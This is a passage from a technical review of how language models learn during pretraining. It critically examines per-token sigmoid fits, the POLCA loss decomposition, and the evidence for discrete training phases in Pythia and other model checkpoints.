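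On all three axes, the average of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the measured loss. The heavy-tailed spectrum of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also appeared on the other two axes, where the reconstructed rate of loss reduction again closely matched the measured rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on models with 19 million parameters, using several combinations of training data and tokeniser. The reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate.

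The learning times also make sense. On average, the model learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one. It learned tokens from books, papers and general web text early, then those from mathematics, then those from reasoning and code.

Wang and colleagues argue that the pulse has nearly the same shape whatever the text. They sorted the tokens into seven kinds of text and found that the average pulse of each kind had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average. But this measure is not very sensitive, since two logistic pulses have a similarity of 0.994 even if one is 18% wider than the other. If the pulses come from the fitted sigmoids, as their definition suggests, each one is logistic by construction, and only its width and height can vary.

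### What a single sigmoid leaves out

A fit with one sigmoid can find only one transition per token. Wang and colleagues say that a token may depend on several regularities in the language, and suggest that the model learns the token when it learns the last of them. One sigmoid is then enough if the earlier regularities don't lower the loss on their own. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports such cases, where networks learned intermediate steps of a calculation before the loss on the task began to fall. Removing individual steps showed that the networks needed them.

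In the parity task, by contrast, learning one of the two skills already lowers the loss. Suppose a token's loss falls in two equal, sudden steps that are a distance D apart. The best-fitting single sigmoid with the correct starting and final levels has a width of about 0.36D and is centred midway between the steps, so it shows a gradual transition centred on a period when the loss was flat.

This mistake would hardly affect the total. Suppose every token is learned in two such steps, and the density of their midpoints is proportional to 1/τ. Once training has lasted more than ten times D, the rate of loss reduction calculated from the single sigmoids differs from the true rate by less than 0.2%. A close reconstruction is therefore good evidence of how much learning happens at each time, but it reveals little about how any one token is learned.

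*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* tracked the losses of individual tokens in OLMo-2 models and found them varied and often noisy, with "no obvious shared parametric form". This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues outright, since they use the sigmoid only to extract the main drop from a noisy curve. But their figures for reconstruction quality describe the total loss, not the individual fits. A better test would fit one sigmoid, two sigmoids and a power law to each token's loss curve, then compare how well they predict checkpoints left out of the fit.

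### Repeated seeds

A drop that recurs at the same time in several runs is unlikely to be noise. Wang and colleagues show example tokens from three runs with different seeds, and the drops look alike, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how common this is.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, with different seeds and data orders, and measured the loss on the same million tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The times at which tokens were half learned correlated at 0.84 between runs.

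The 99.93% partly reflects how hard each token is rather than when its loss changes. A token's final loss had a correlation of 0.98 between runs, which would bring the two curves close together even if their timing differed in detail. The correlation of 0.84 is more direct evidence about timing. But a token's frequency in the training data accounts for 76% of the variation in learning times, so a large part of this agreement arises because frequent tokens are learned earlier.

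In the same runs, one sigmoid may not be enough to describe a token's loss. Some tokens had both peaks and dips, so Chang and colleagues instead fitted a flexible curve with 25 straight segments. Of 269 tokens that the model predicted very well in the end despite a lot of forgetting during training, 92% had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. Such peaks and dips often recurred in runs with other seeds, which confirms many of the sudden changes and shows that some tokens have more than one.

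These are extreme cases, chosen from a million tokens. They don't tell us what share of ordinary tokens would need a second sigmoid.

### Synthetic data

Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 23. Each problem combined additions, subtractions and multiplications, and its length, from 1 to 10, set the difficulty. Only the answer counted towards the loss.

The model learned short problems first and long ones last. When all lengths were equally common, the total loss fell almost in a straight line instead of a power law. The reconstruction from single-token sigmoids worked for this mix and for one in which long problems were rare. This is good evidence that the mix of difficulties shapes the total curve, because the researchers set the mix themselves.

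The experiment doesn't test tokens that depend on several skills. Each problem had a single correct answer token, whose loss typically started near the level expected from guessing among 23 numbers and ended near zero. Wang and colleagues chose this design because it gives each example a sharply defined learning event. To test whether the method can recover several learning events per example, they would need a task like the paired parities, where partial knowledge lowers the loss to a known level.

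Even here, the pulses weren't identical. After the researchers lined up the average pulses of tokens learned at different times, one shape accounted for 86.3% of their variation, and a second shape brought the total to 94.8%.

Models trained on the two mixtures also learned the same 5,955 problems in only roughly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. The ranks varied more among problems learned late, so a token's learning time in one run is a rough guide to when it will be learned in another.

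### Using learning times to choose the data

Wang and colleagues then used learning times to adjust the mix of training data. They estimated the learning times of a billion tokens from a reference run of a 290-million-parameter model. They ranked the training samples by the share of their tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

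This shows that learning times contain useful information about what a model can learn next. It is weaker evidence for the sigmoid, because ranking the samples by how much their loss fell between the same two steps might work just as well and would need no fitted curve. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted power laws to the loss of whole samples, kept adjusting the mixture during training, and got about the same speed-up, a factor of 1.12.

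The gains were much larger on the arithmetic task. The researchers divided the problems into 100 groups by learning time and moved 10% of the sampling probability to one group at a time. Groups 25 to 30 helped most when they resumed training from a quarter of the way through, groups 50 to 60 from halfway, and groups 70 to 90 from three quarters. Putting the extra probability on problems that the reference run learned just after the restart point made training reach its target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast.

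The extra examples made learning events happen earlier but didn't consistently make them sharper. The best groups shifted steadily during training, with no sign of a few fixed stages, so what the model could learn next depended on how far it had got.

### Splitting each token's loss by weight direction

If a token depends on two skills that the model learns at overlapping times, splitting the loss by token can't separate them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to do so by splitting each token's loss again, according to the direction in which the weights moved. They call the method POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It has five steps:

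1. At regular intervals in training, calculate the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply. This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each new direction must be at right angles to those already chosen.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token.
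3. Add up these changes over training. The result is the token's projected loss in that direction.
4. Discard directions in which the average projected loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
5. For each direction separately, group tokens whose projected losses have similar curves.

For a direction b, a weight change Δθ and a token with loss ℓ, the main term in the second step is

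(b · Δθ) × (b · ∇ℓ).

The change in a token's loss attributed to movement along a weight direction b is the distance moved along b multiplied by the slope of the token's loss in that direction. If the weights move by 0.02 along b and the slope is −5, the movement accounts for a fall of 0.1 in the token's loss.

The slope changes as the weights move, so estimating the change in loss from the starting slope alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose the loss along b is shaped like a valley, and the weights jump from one side to a point equally high on the other. The loss hasn't changed, but the estimate would be a large fall. POLCA therefore adds a correction for curvature, which is roughly equivalent to averaging the slopes at the two checkpoints.

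### The arithmetic test

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills, training a transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer requires addition in its own column, and some also require a carry from the column to the right.

Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the columns but not the carries. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, 51.4% of the digits involved one. With random numbers, about 47% of all tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so simply putting those two columns together would do almost as well. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the digits involved a carry.

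They also counted clusters with hidden breakthroughs, meaning that the break in the curve came, on average, after step 1,000, when the total loss had levelled off. They located breaks with the change-of-slope formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
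| Loss change due to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The carry result is convincing because Kangaslahti and colleagues could check it against the true carries. But the Hessian directions account for only part of the improvement over the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss gives a single clustering, while POLCA gives up to 50, and the table reports the best cluster among them. Random directions give just as many clusterings and also produce a cluster made up mostly of carries, so most of the improvement comes from splitting the loss by direction, regardless of which directions are used.

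The choice of direction matters much more for hidden breakthroughs. Their definition is a problem because it sets no minimum size for a break. Even a curve that only fluctuates would count, since it has a largest bend somewhere, on average near the middle of the 10,000-step run. Averaging creates another problem. If four fifths of a cluster's tokens break at step 200 and the rest at step 5,000, the average is 1,160 and the whole cluster counts as hidden. The published formula also lacks the change of sign that a falling curve needs, so it would mark the ends of drops.

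The low figure for random directions suggests that ordinary noise doesn't produce many late breaks. But the weights tend to oscillate in directions of high curvature, and this could produce late breaks without any learning. POLCA already discards some of these directions in its fourth step. Counting breaks in those discarded directions would show how often oscillation alone meets the definition.

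### How the result depends on the directions

The analyst's choice of directions can affect whether a breakthrough appears. Suppose the loss falls at a constant rate while the weights move along direction b₁ for 100 steps and then along b₂ for another 100. The projected loss in b₁ falls and then abruptly stops falling, while the projected loss in b₂ is flat and then starts to fall. These curves look like two separate learning events.

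If the analyst rotates the two directions by 45 degrees, each step moves the weights equally far along both new directions, and each direction accounts for half the fall in loss. Both projected losses are then straight lines. The two descriptions of the training run are equally accurate. The weights' path does turn, but the analyst needs a reason other than accuracy to prefer the directions in which the turn looks like two breakthroughs.

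Kangaslahti and colleagues say they use the Hessian because directions of high curvature are likely to matter for particular groups of examples, and because earlier work suggested that training happens mostly within those directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies in the few directions where the loss curves most.

Later experiments in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) complicate this. The loss stopped falling when the researchers allowed movement only in the directions of highest curvature, but fell as usual when they blocked those directions. A direction can therefore have a large gradient and contribute little to lasting progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues recognise that the very top directions mostly reflect oscillation, so they keep adding directions throughout training and then filter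 them. They regard the best choice of directions as an open question, and note that one direction may mix several concepts and that directions which aren't at right angles might separate them better.

Filtering the tokens also makes the curves look more orderly. In the arithmetic model, it removed 47% of the tokens in an average direction, and in a later test on English it removed 53%. If movement in a direction had no consistent effect on the loss, about half of the tokens would get worse by chance, so both figures are close to what noise would produce. The filter keeps only curves that end lower than they began, so their overall fall is not evidence that the direction represents learning. The timing of the fall and the kinds of tokens that share it are more informative, because the filter doesn't select for either.

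### The English model

For a test on natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They calculated 30 directions and kept the 26 in which the average projected loss fell. In 22 of these, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description. A cluster qualified if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of its tokens, or of the tokens at one of the three positions before them.

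One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. The projected loss of one group tended to rise as the other's fell, a trade-off that an average over all tokens would mostly hide. When the researchers clustered the ordinary loss curves, they found only one simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens, and saw breakthroughs only very early in training.

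English has no skills known in advance, like the carries in arithmetic, to check the clusters against. The researchers refined the labels by hand after looking at the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster, so the labels don't independently confirm that the model acquired a particular skill. The comparison with random directions used only the arithmetic model. Repeating it on the English model would show how often grammatical clusters appear in directions not chosen using the Hessian. A stronger test would be to retrain the model while blocking movement in one direction, as Honarvar did with modes of weight change, and see whether the loss is higher only on the predicted tokens.

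The method also needs many checkpoints, because it treats the weights as moving in a straight line between them. The English model had one every 200 steps, while most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that work on larger models may have to use fewer checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find, which would leave less information for the clustering.

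### From token transitions to stages of the model

Thousands of token transitions divide a run into stages only if they cluster in time. A power-law spectrum of learning times has no natural place for a boundary, because its shape stays the same when the time axis is stretched. For example, if the density of learning times is proportional to 1/τ, the model learns as many tokens between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 10,000 and 20,000. Token frequency, the best predictor of learning time that Chang and colleagues found, varies continuously, so there is no reason to expect gaps in the learning times.

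Groups of tokens could still be learned together within a broad spectrum. When the small language model formed its induction circuit, its predictions for many repeated tokens improved over the same period. Comparing runs with different seeds could help find such groups. If one circuit improves predictions for a thousand tokens and forms later than usual in one run, the model should learn all thousand late in that run. Tokens that merely have similar frequencies needn't shift together. The five runs of Chang and colleagues would be suitable data because they share the same million test tokens.

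Minniti and colleagues tried to find shared events in a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words. For each stretch of training, they estimated how much the weight updates helped each prediction. They approximated the resulting table of estimates with 13 factors, each with its own set of predictions and its own time course. For three factors, nearly all the learning happened before the first checkpoint saved after the start of training. The others formed separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500.

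The count of 13 factors depends on the stopping rule. They stopped once another factor would explain less than 3% of the original squared error, and a finer analysis gave 22. They haven't yet tested the method on natural language, and they note that one would have to check whether the same units recur in other runs.

A model can also go through recognisable periods without its predictions for different tokens changing at the same time. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions most closely resembled those of a table of token frequencies. They later came closest to tables based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order. These peaks in resemblance describe the predictions overall, and individual tokens may improve at many different times between them. The peaks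 show the order of the periods but not where one ends and the next begins.

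## What do the checkpoints of larger language models show?

Researchers who train a small model can save it as often as they like. For models with billions of parameters, they mostly depend on checkpoints that a few developers have published, usually those of the Pythia family. Studies of these checkpoints divide training into two to five phases. Some of the boundaries seem to match, but the spacing of the checkpoints limits how much researchers can conclude from a match.

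### What the saved checkpoints can resolve

Pythia's 154 checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so a run of 143,000 steps covers 300 billion tokens.

Even without noise, this schedule limits which transitions are visible. Suppose an analyst wants at least two checkpoints during the rise from 10% to 90%, which takes 4.4 widths. If neighbouring checkpoints are a distance Δ apart, this is certain only when

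4.4s ≥ 2Δ, or s ≥ 0.46Δ.

On the doubling part of the schedule, Δ is ln 2 in logarithmic time. Later it is 1,000 steps.

| Around step | Narrowest width, in steps | Narrowest width, in ln t |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 81 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 455 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 455 | 0.0046 |

A transition shorter than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints still appears as a jump from one to the next, but the analyst can't tell how long it lasted. On a logarithmic time scale, the checkpoints are about 70 times farther apart at the start of training than around step 100,000.

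Separating two transitions on one curve is harder. Even two abrupt transitions produce separate peaks in the rate of change only if a full interval between checkpoints lies between them. To guarantee that, their centres must be two intervals apart, which means a factor of 4 in step number during the first 2,000 steps and 2,000 steps after that. Abrupt changes at steps 300 and 900 would look like a single broad change, however precise the measurements.

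Many studies use only some of the checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints whose step numbers roughly doubled each time throughout the run, so they had none between steps 64,000 and 128,000. The narrowest transition they could resolve there is about 20,000 steps wide, 44 times the limit with all the checkpoints.

Other model families often lack early checkpoints. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare Pythia with OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, but its developers released no checkpoints from the period when Pythia starts to learn word forms. Fehlauer and colleagues could look for only the last two of their four phases in a set of BERT models, because the set has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000. When a study reports the same phases in several model families, the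 evidence for the early phases often comes only from Pythia.

### Changes in the first few billion tokens

The best-known early change was found in models outside the Pythia family. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and ran a single PCA on these losses for the checkpoints of several models. The models' trajectories changed direction between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1–2% of training for the large models. In the same period, the models formed induction heads, the attention heads that do the copying in an induction circuit, and became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

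In Hoogland and colleagues' denser checkpoints, this turn appears as a smooth bend. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, and the improvement in prediction shifted too, which is a better argument than the PCA plot. Pythia's checkpoints are too sparse to show the shape of such a change, because only one, at step 2,000, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

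Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much the predictions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters differ between seeds. They describe four phases: the predictions hardly change until step 16, become more alike until step 256 as all the models learn word frequencies, diverge until about step 2,000 as the models start to use context, and then slowly converge again, though barely in the smallest models.

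*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* covers more kinds of model, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Besides transformers, it includes two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, a regression predicts the model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The weight on frequency rises to a peak, then falls while the weight on the four-word context rises. Finally, both level off. Every model goes through these phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally go through them earlier than smaller ones, while in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one is later.

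Grammar improves over the same period. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared a few checkpoints using a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of internal features for several checkpoints at once. They chose the checkpoints from plots of subject–verb agreement accuracy and of similarity between the models' internal activations. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they picked steps 64, 512 and 2,000 and the end of training. Its accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between steps 64 and 2,000, with a smaller bend near step 512.

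The choice of checkpoints limits how precisely the crosscoder can date any feature. If it compares steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000, a feature that matters only at the last checkpoint could have formed at any time in the final 98.6% of training.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found an abrupt-looking change a little earlier. They described a document's internal vectors with two numbers. The first is how far the vectors' average lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the effective number of directions in which the vectors vary. These numbers trace a path as the document passes through the layers. The paths settled in one small region in eight trained models, but drifted away from it in most untrained ones.

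Song and colleagues then measured 19 checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states inside the region jumped from almost none to the vast majority, which they interpret as a phase transition. These steps are neighbouring checkpoints, so the change could have taken 200 steps or five. Counting states inside a region can also exaggerate abruptness, because a slow drift produces a jump in the count when many documents cross the border together. In the same interval, the dependence of each layer's movement on the previous layer's movement fell to nearly zero, which is harder to explain this way because the measurement doesn't involve counting.

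### Learning to read out an answer

The same ability can appear at different points in training depending on whether researchers measure a model's outputs or its internal states. A model converts an internal vector into scores for possible next tokens using a matrix called the readout, which it also has to learn. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify whether a subject was singular or plural from the internal vectors of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. By training step 512, the classifiers were nearly perfect, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

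They also followed the readout itself through 32 checkpoints, using a crosscoder fitted to its weights. In three Pythia models, several kinds of change coincided between about steps 512 and 1,600. To test whether this could be chance, they shifted each measure in time separately and checked how often the shifted measures coincided as strongly as the originals (p = 0.005 for two models and 0.04 for the largest). Cruder measures of how far the readout moved peaked slightly earlier, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512.

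This window contains step 1,430, where the learning-rate warm-up ends in every Pythia run. To find out what sets the timing, He and colleagues trained small models with different learning rates for the readout. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warm-up made no visible difference.

A simple calculation accounts for both results. During warm-up the learning rate grows in proportion to the step t, so the sum of the readout's learning rates up to t is proportional to

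m t²/W,

where m is the readout's multiplier and W is the length of the warm-up. Suppose a feature peaks when this sum reaches a fixed value. Then a fourfold m halves the peak step, as observed, and half the warm-up moves the peak earlier by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The checkpoints were a factor of 2 apart, so they could easily have missed such a shift. The experiment is good evidence that the learning rate affects the timing, and it doesn't clear the warm-up.

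### Slower changes later in training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked how many directions a model's final internal vectors effectively use. If pᵢ is the share of variance along direction i, their measure is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which equals k when k directions share the variance equally. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the measure falls during the learning-rate warm-up, then rises, then falls again. The models' agreement with phrase statistics peaks towards the end of the rise, and most of their improvement on factual questions comes during the second fall. Two OLMo 2 models follow the same sequence, but the larger one may go through further rises and falls late in its much longer run.

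A different measure also gives three phases. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, compared a model's predictions at every pair of positions in a long text. The share of pairs closer than a distance ε grows roughly as ε^d, where d is the correlation dimension. As Pythia models train, d drops quickly, rises, then declines gradually. Outside Pythia, they confirmed only the final decline, because early checkpoints weren't available. In the 14- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models, however, d rises to about 8 near the end of training, and the models get worse at repeating a sequence of symbols.

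Du and Tanaka-Ishii also varied the amount of context given to trained models. The dimension was about 3 with one token of context, about 8 with 32 tokens, and about 6.5 with much longer contexts. The rise and decline during training could therefore come from models gradually learning to use longer contexts, with no sharp event between the two phases.

Some late boundaries depend heavily on the method. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed the largest internal value in each layer, divided by the median, in nine Pythia models. Most middle layers rose throughout training, while the first and last few layers usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. The paper describes the peak as a sign of two-stage development. But one smooth formula fits nearly every layer, with an average R² of 0.984:

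A e^(−λx) ln x + K, where x = γt + t₀.

Setting the curve's derivative to zero gives x ln x = 1/λ. For positive λ, this equation has exactly one solution above x = 1, so the curve peaks once, with no abrupt change at the peak. A layer that seems only to rise may peak after step 143,000.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". Pythia models start to assign higher probabilities to the correct forms before 100 million tokens of training, and this tendency levels off somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. The similarity between each word's internal vector and its final version levels off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo 3.

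Both figures are about a third of the way through the run, which is suspicious because the measure compares every checkpoint with the last one, so its value at a given step depends on when training stopped. For a random walk of length T in many dimensions, the similarity at step t would be √(t/T). On a logarithmic axis, this curve also stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply.

### The boundaries on one axis

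The next table gives the Pythia results in tokens. Three of the studies identify at least some phases by the shape of a curve rather than by a fixed point in training.

| Measure and year | Models | Phases | Boundaries, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in PCA of token losses (2022) | Up to 13B parameters | One change | 2.5–5 |
| Disagreement between seeds (2025) | Pythia, 14M–410M | 4 | 0.03, 0.5, 4.2 |
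| Word frequency and context (2025) | Pythia, 14M–12B, and others | 3 | Differ by model |
| Directions used (2025) | Pythia, 160M–12B | 3 | About 3, then by shape |
| Correlation dimension (2025) | Pythia, 14M–12B | 3 | By shape |
| Grammar and activations (2025) | Pythia, 1B | Not counted | 0.13, 1.1, 4.2 |
| Grammar and activations (2025) | OLMo, 1B | Not counted | 2, 4, 33 |
| Grammar and activations (2025) | BLOOM, 1B | Not counted | 0.55, 6, 55 |
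| Largest activations (2025) | Pythia, 14M–12B | 2 in outer layers | Before 126 |
| Word forms (2026) | Pythia, 70M–12B | 3 | Before 0.1, then 1–10 |
| Word forms (2026) | OLMo 3, 7B | 3, start unseen | 10–100 |
| Similarity to final vectors (2026) | Pythia, 70M–12B | 3 | After 1, then after 100 |
| Readout (2026) | Pythia, 160M–6.9B | One window | 1.1–3.4 |
| Readout (2026) | OLMo 2, 7B | One window, p = 0.12 | 40–120 |
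| Paths through the layers (2026) | Pythia, 1.4B | 2 | 0.5–1.1 |

Most of the dated Pythia results have a boundary between 0.5 and 5 billion tokens. This range covers about a fifth of the run on a logarithmic axis, so the agreement is fairly loose. After 5 billion tokens there is little agreement.

Closer matches in timing are weaker evidence of a connection than they seem, because Pythia has only four checkpoints between 0.5 and 5 billion tokens, at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. If two unrelated measures each changed at one of these four checkpoints at random, they would change at the same one a quarter of the time. One such match is the boundary at 4.2 billion tokens, which appears both for disagreement between seeds and for grammar.

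At least five of the studies also analysed the same training run of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so any quirk of that run could appear in all five. The original Pythia models of different sizes share the order of their training data and the length of their warm-up, so matching results across sizes are less independent than they seem.

The token counts at which these changes occur differ widely between model families. Preference for correct word forms levels off about ten times later in OLMo 3 than in Pythia, and the readout window of OLMo 2, if it is real, is about 35 times later than Pythia's. The windows are much closer as a share of the run, at 0.4–1.1% for Pythia and 1–3% for OLMo 2. But the planned length of a run affects early training only through the learning-rate schedule, so a match in percentages is at least as much evidence for an effect of the schedule, or of how researchers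 spaced the checkpoints, as for a common order of learning.

Tokens are not clearly the right axis either. In the study of behavioural phases, models that processed about 0.5 million tokens per step generally went through the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which processed 2 million. If the number of tokens set the timing, those models would have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia.

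### How much the seeds differ

*PolyPythias* gives the most direct evidence on the effect of random seeds. The next table shows the average training step (in thousands) at which each change of state occurs in its hidden Markov models, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
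| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The researchers fixed the number of states at five for every size, so the number of changes isn't a finding. The zero in the table means that all ten runs changed state at the same checkpoint, but the changes could still have happened up to 1,000 steps apart.

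This variation blurs a boundary when curves are averaged across runs. Even if every run changes abruptly, the average looks like a sigmoid of width σ/1.81, where σ is the standard deviation of the timing. For the second change in the 160-million-parameter model, this width is about 440 steps, close to the limit that the checkpoints already impose. For the 14-million-parameter model, it is about 1,900 steps.

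In the 410-million-parameter model, the blurred width is about 13,000 steps, even though the table leaves out the two unstable runs. The first two changes are 17,000 steps apart, or about 1.3 blurred widths, so they would merge completely in an average over seeds. This is the largest size with repeated runs, and *PolyPythias* does not explain the wide spread.

For the smaller models, the boundaries between states repeat closely across seeds, but this doesn't show that they mark real events. After its first change of state, the 14-million-parameter model spends 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps in the remaining four states. Cutting a steady drift into four pieces would give similar lengths and put the boundaries in the same places for every seed.

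The broader division in *PolyPythias*, with a boundary near step 10,000, also has a sampling problem. The researchers measured test scores and agreement between seeds at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, but at no steps in between. A change "around step 10,000" in those measures could have happened anywhere between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares how much models differ between seeds with how much they change during training. At the end of training, the predictions of 410-million-parameter models with different seeds differ by around 0.1 bits per byte of text. Consecutive checkpoints of one run, 1,000 steps apart, typically differ by 0.05–0.1 soon after warm-up and by 0.01–0.05 later. Ordinary seed differences could therefore hide most late changes if an early checkpoint of one run were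 compared with a late checkpoint of another. The paper also excludes one checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, at step 116,000, because its weights were anomalous. In a search for transitions, such a checkpoint would look like a sudden event.

### A few phases or many small transitions?

These results could mean that language models learn in a few coarse phases, first how common each word is, then short phrases, then how to use longer contexts. The same order appears in three architectures, in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in PolyPythias runs with different data orders. The experiments on induction heads provide evidence that training curves alone can't, because shifting the timing of the internal change also shifted the timing of the change in behaviour.

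On the other reading, each phase is a broad average over many transitions that the measurements can't separate. Nearly all the measures combine thousands of tokens, documents or weights into one number. Finer measurements tend to show more events, spread over more of the run. Examples are Wang and colleagues' token transitions, Manna and colleagues' scattered change points for grammar, and Honarvar's dozens of modes of weight change.

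Several of the observations fit both readings:

- **Agreement across seeds.** If a boundary reflects the average timing of N independent transitions, its spread across seeds is 1/√N of theirs. A hundred transitions that each vary by 30% would give a boundary that varies by 3%. The later boundaries in the PolyPythias models with up to 160 million parameters vary by about 2–11%.
- **Curves that change direction.** A measure that falls and then rises needs at least two transitions with opposite effects. It sets no upper limit on their number.
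- **The order from frequent words to longer contexts.** Separate phases would produce it, but so would a continuous sequence in which common and simple patterns come first.
- **Growth and shrinkage in a simple model.** Li and colleagues reproduced their three phases in a small linear model with classes of unequal frequency and too few dimensions to keep them all apart. The shrinkage disappeared when they made the classes equally common or added dimensions. The model learns rarer classes later, so the same phases can arise from a series of smaller learning events.

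The two readings are also compatible, since induction heads could form in a fairly short, distinct period while most other learning is spread out around it. The existing Pythia checkpoints can't show whether this is the case in the first 2,000 steps, where most of the reported boundaries fall close together.

Denser records would help, and the study of behavioural phases has released one. It has 73 checkpoints for each of 18 runs (three architectures with six seeds each), though the study's own analysis used checkpoints at steps that roughly double. Each run lasts only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That should be enough to show whether the early phases begin and end abruptly, but the runs stop just short of the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues' models began to form induction heads.
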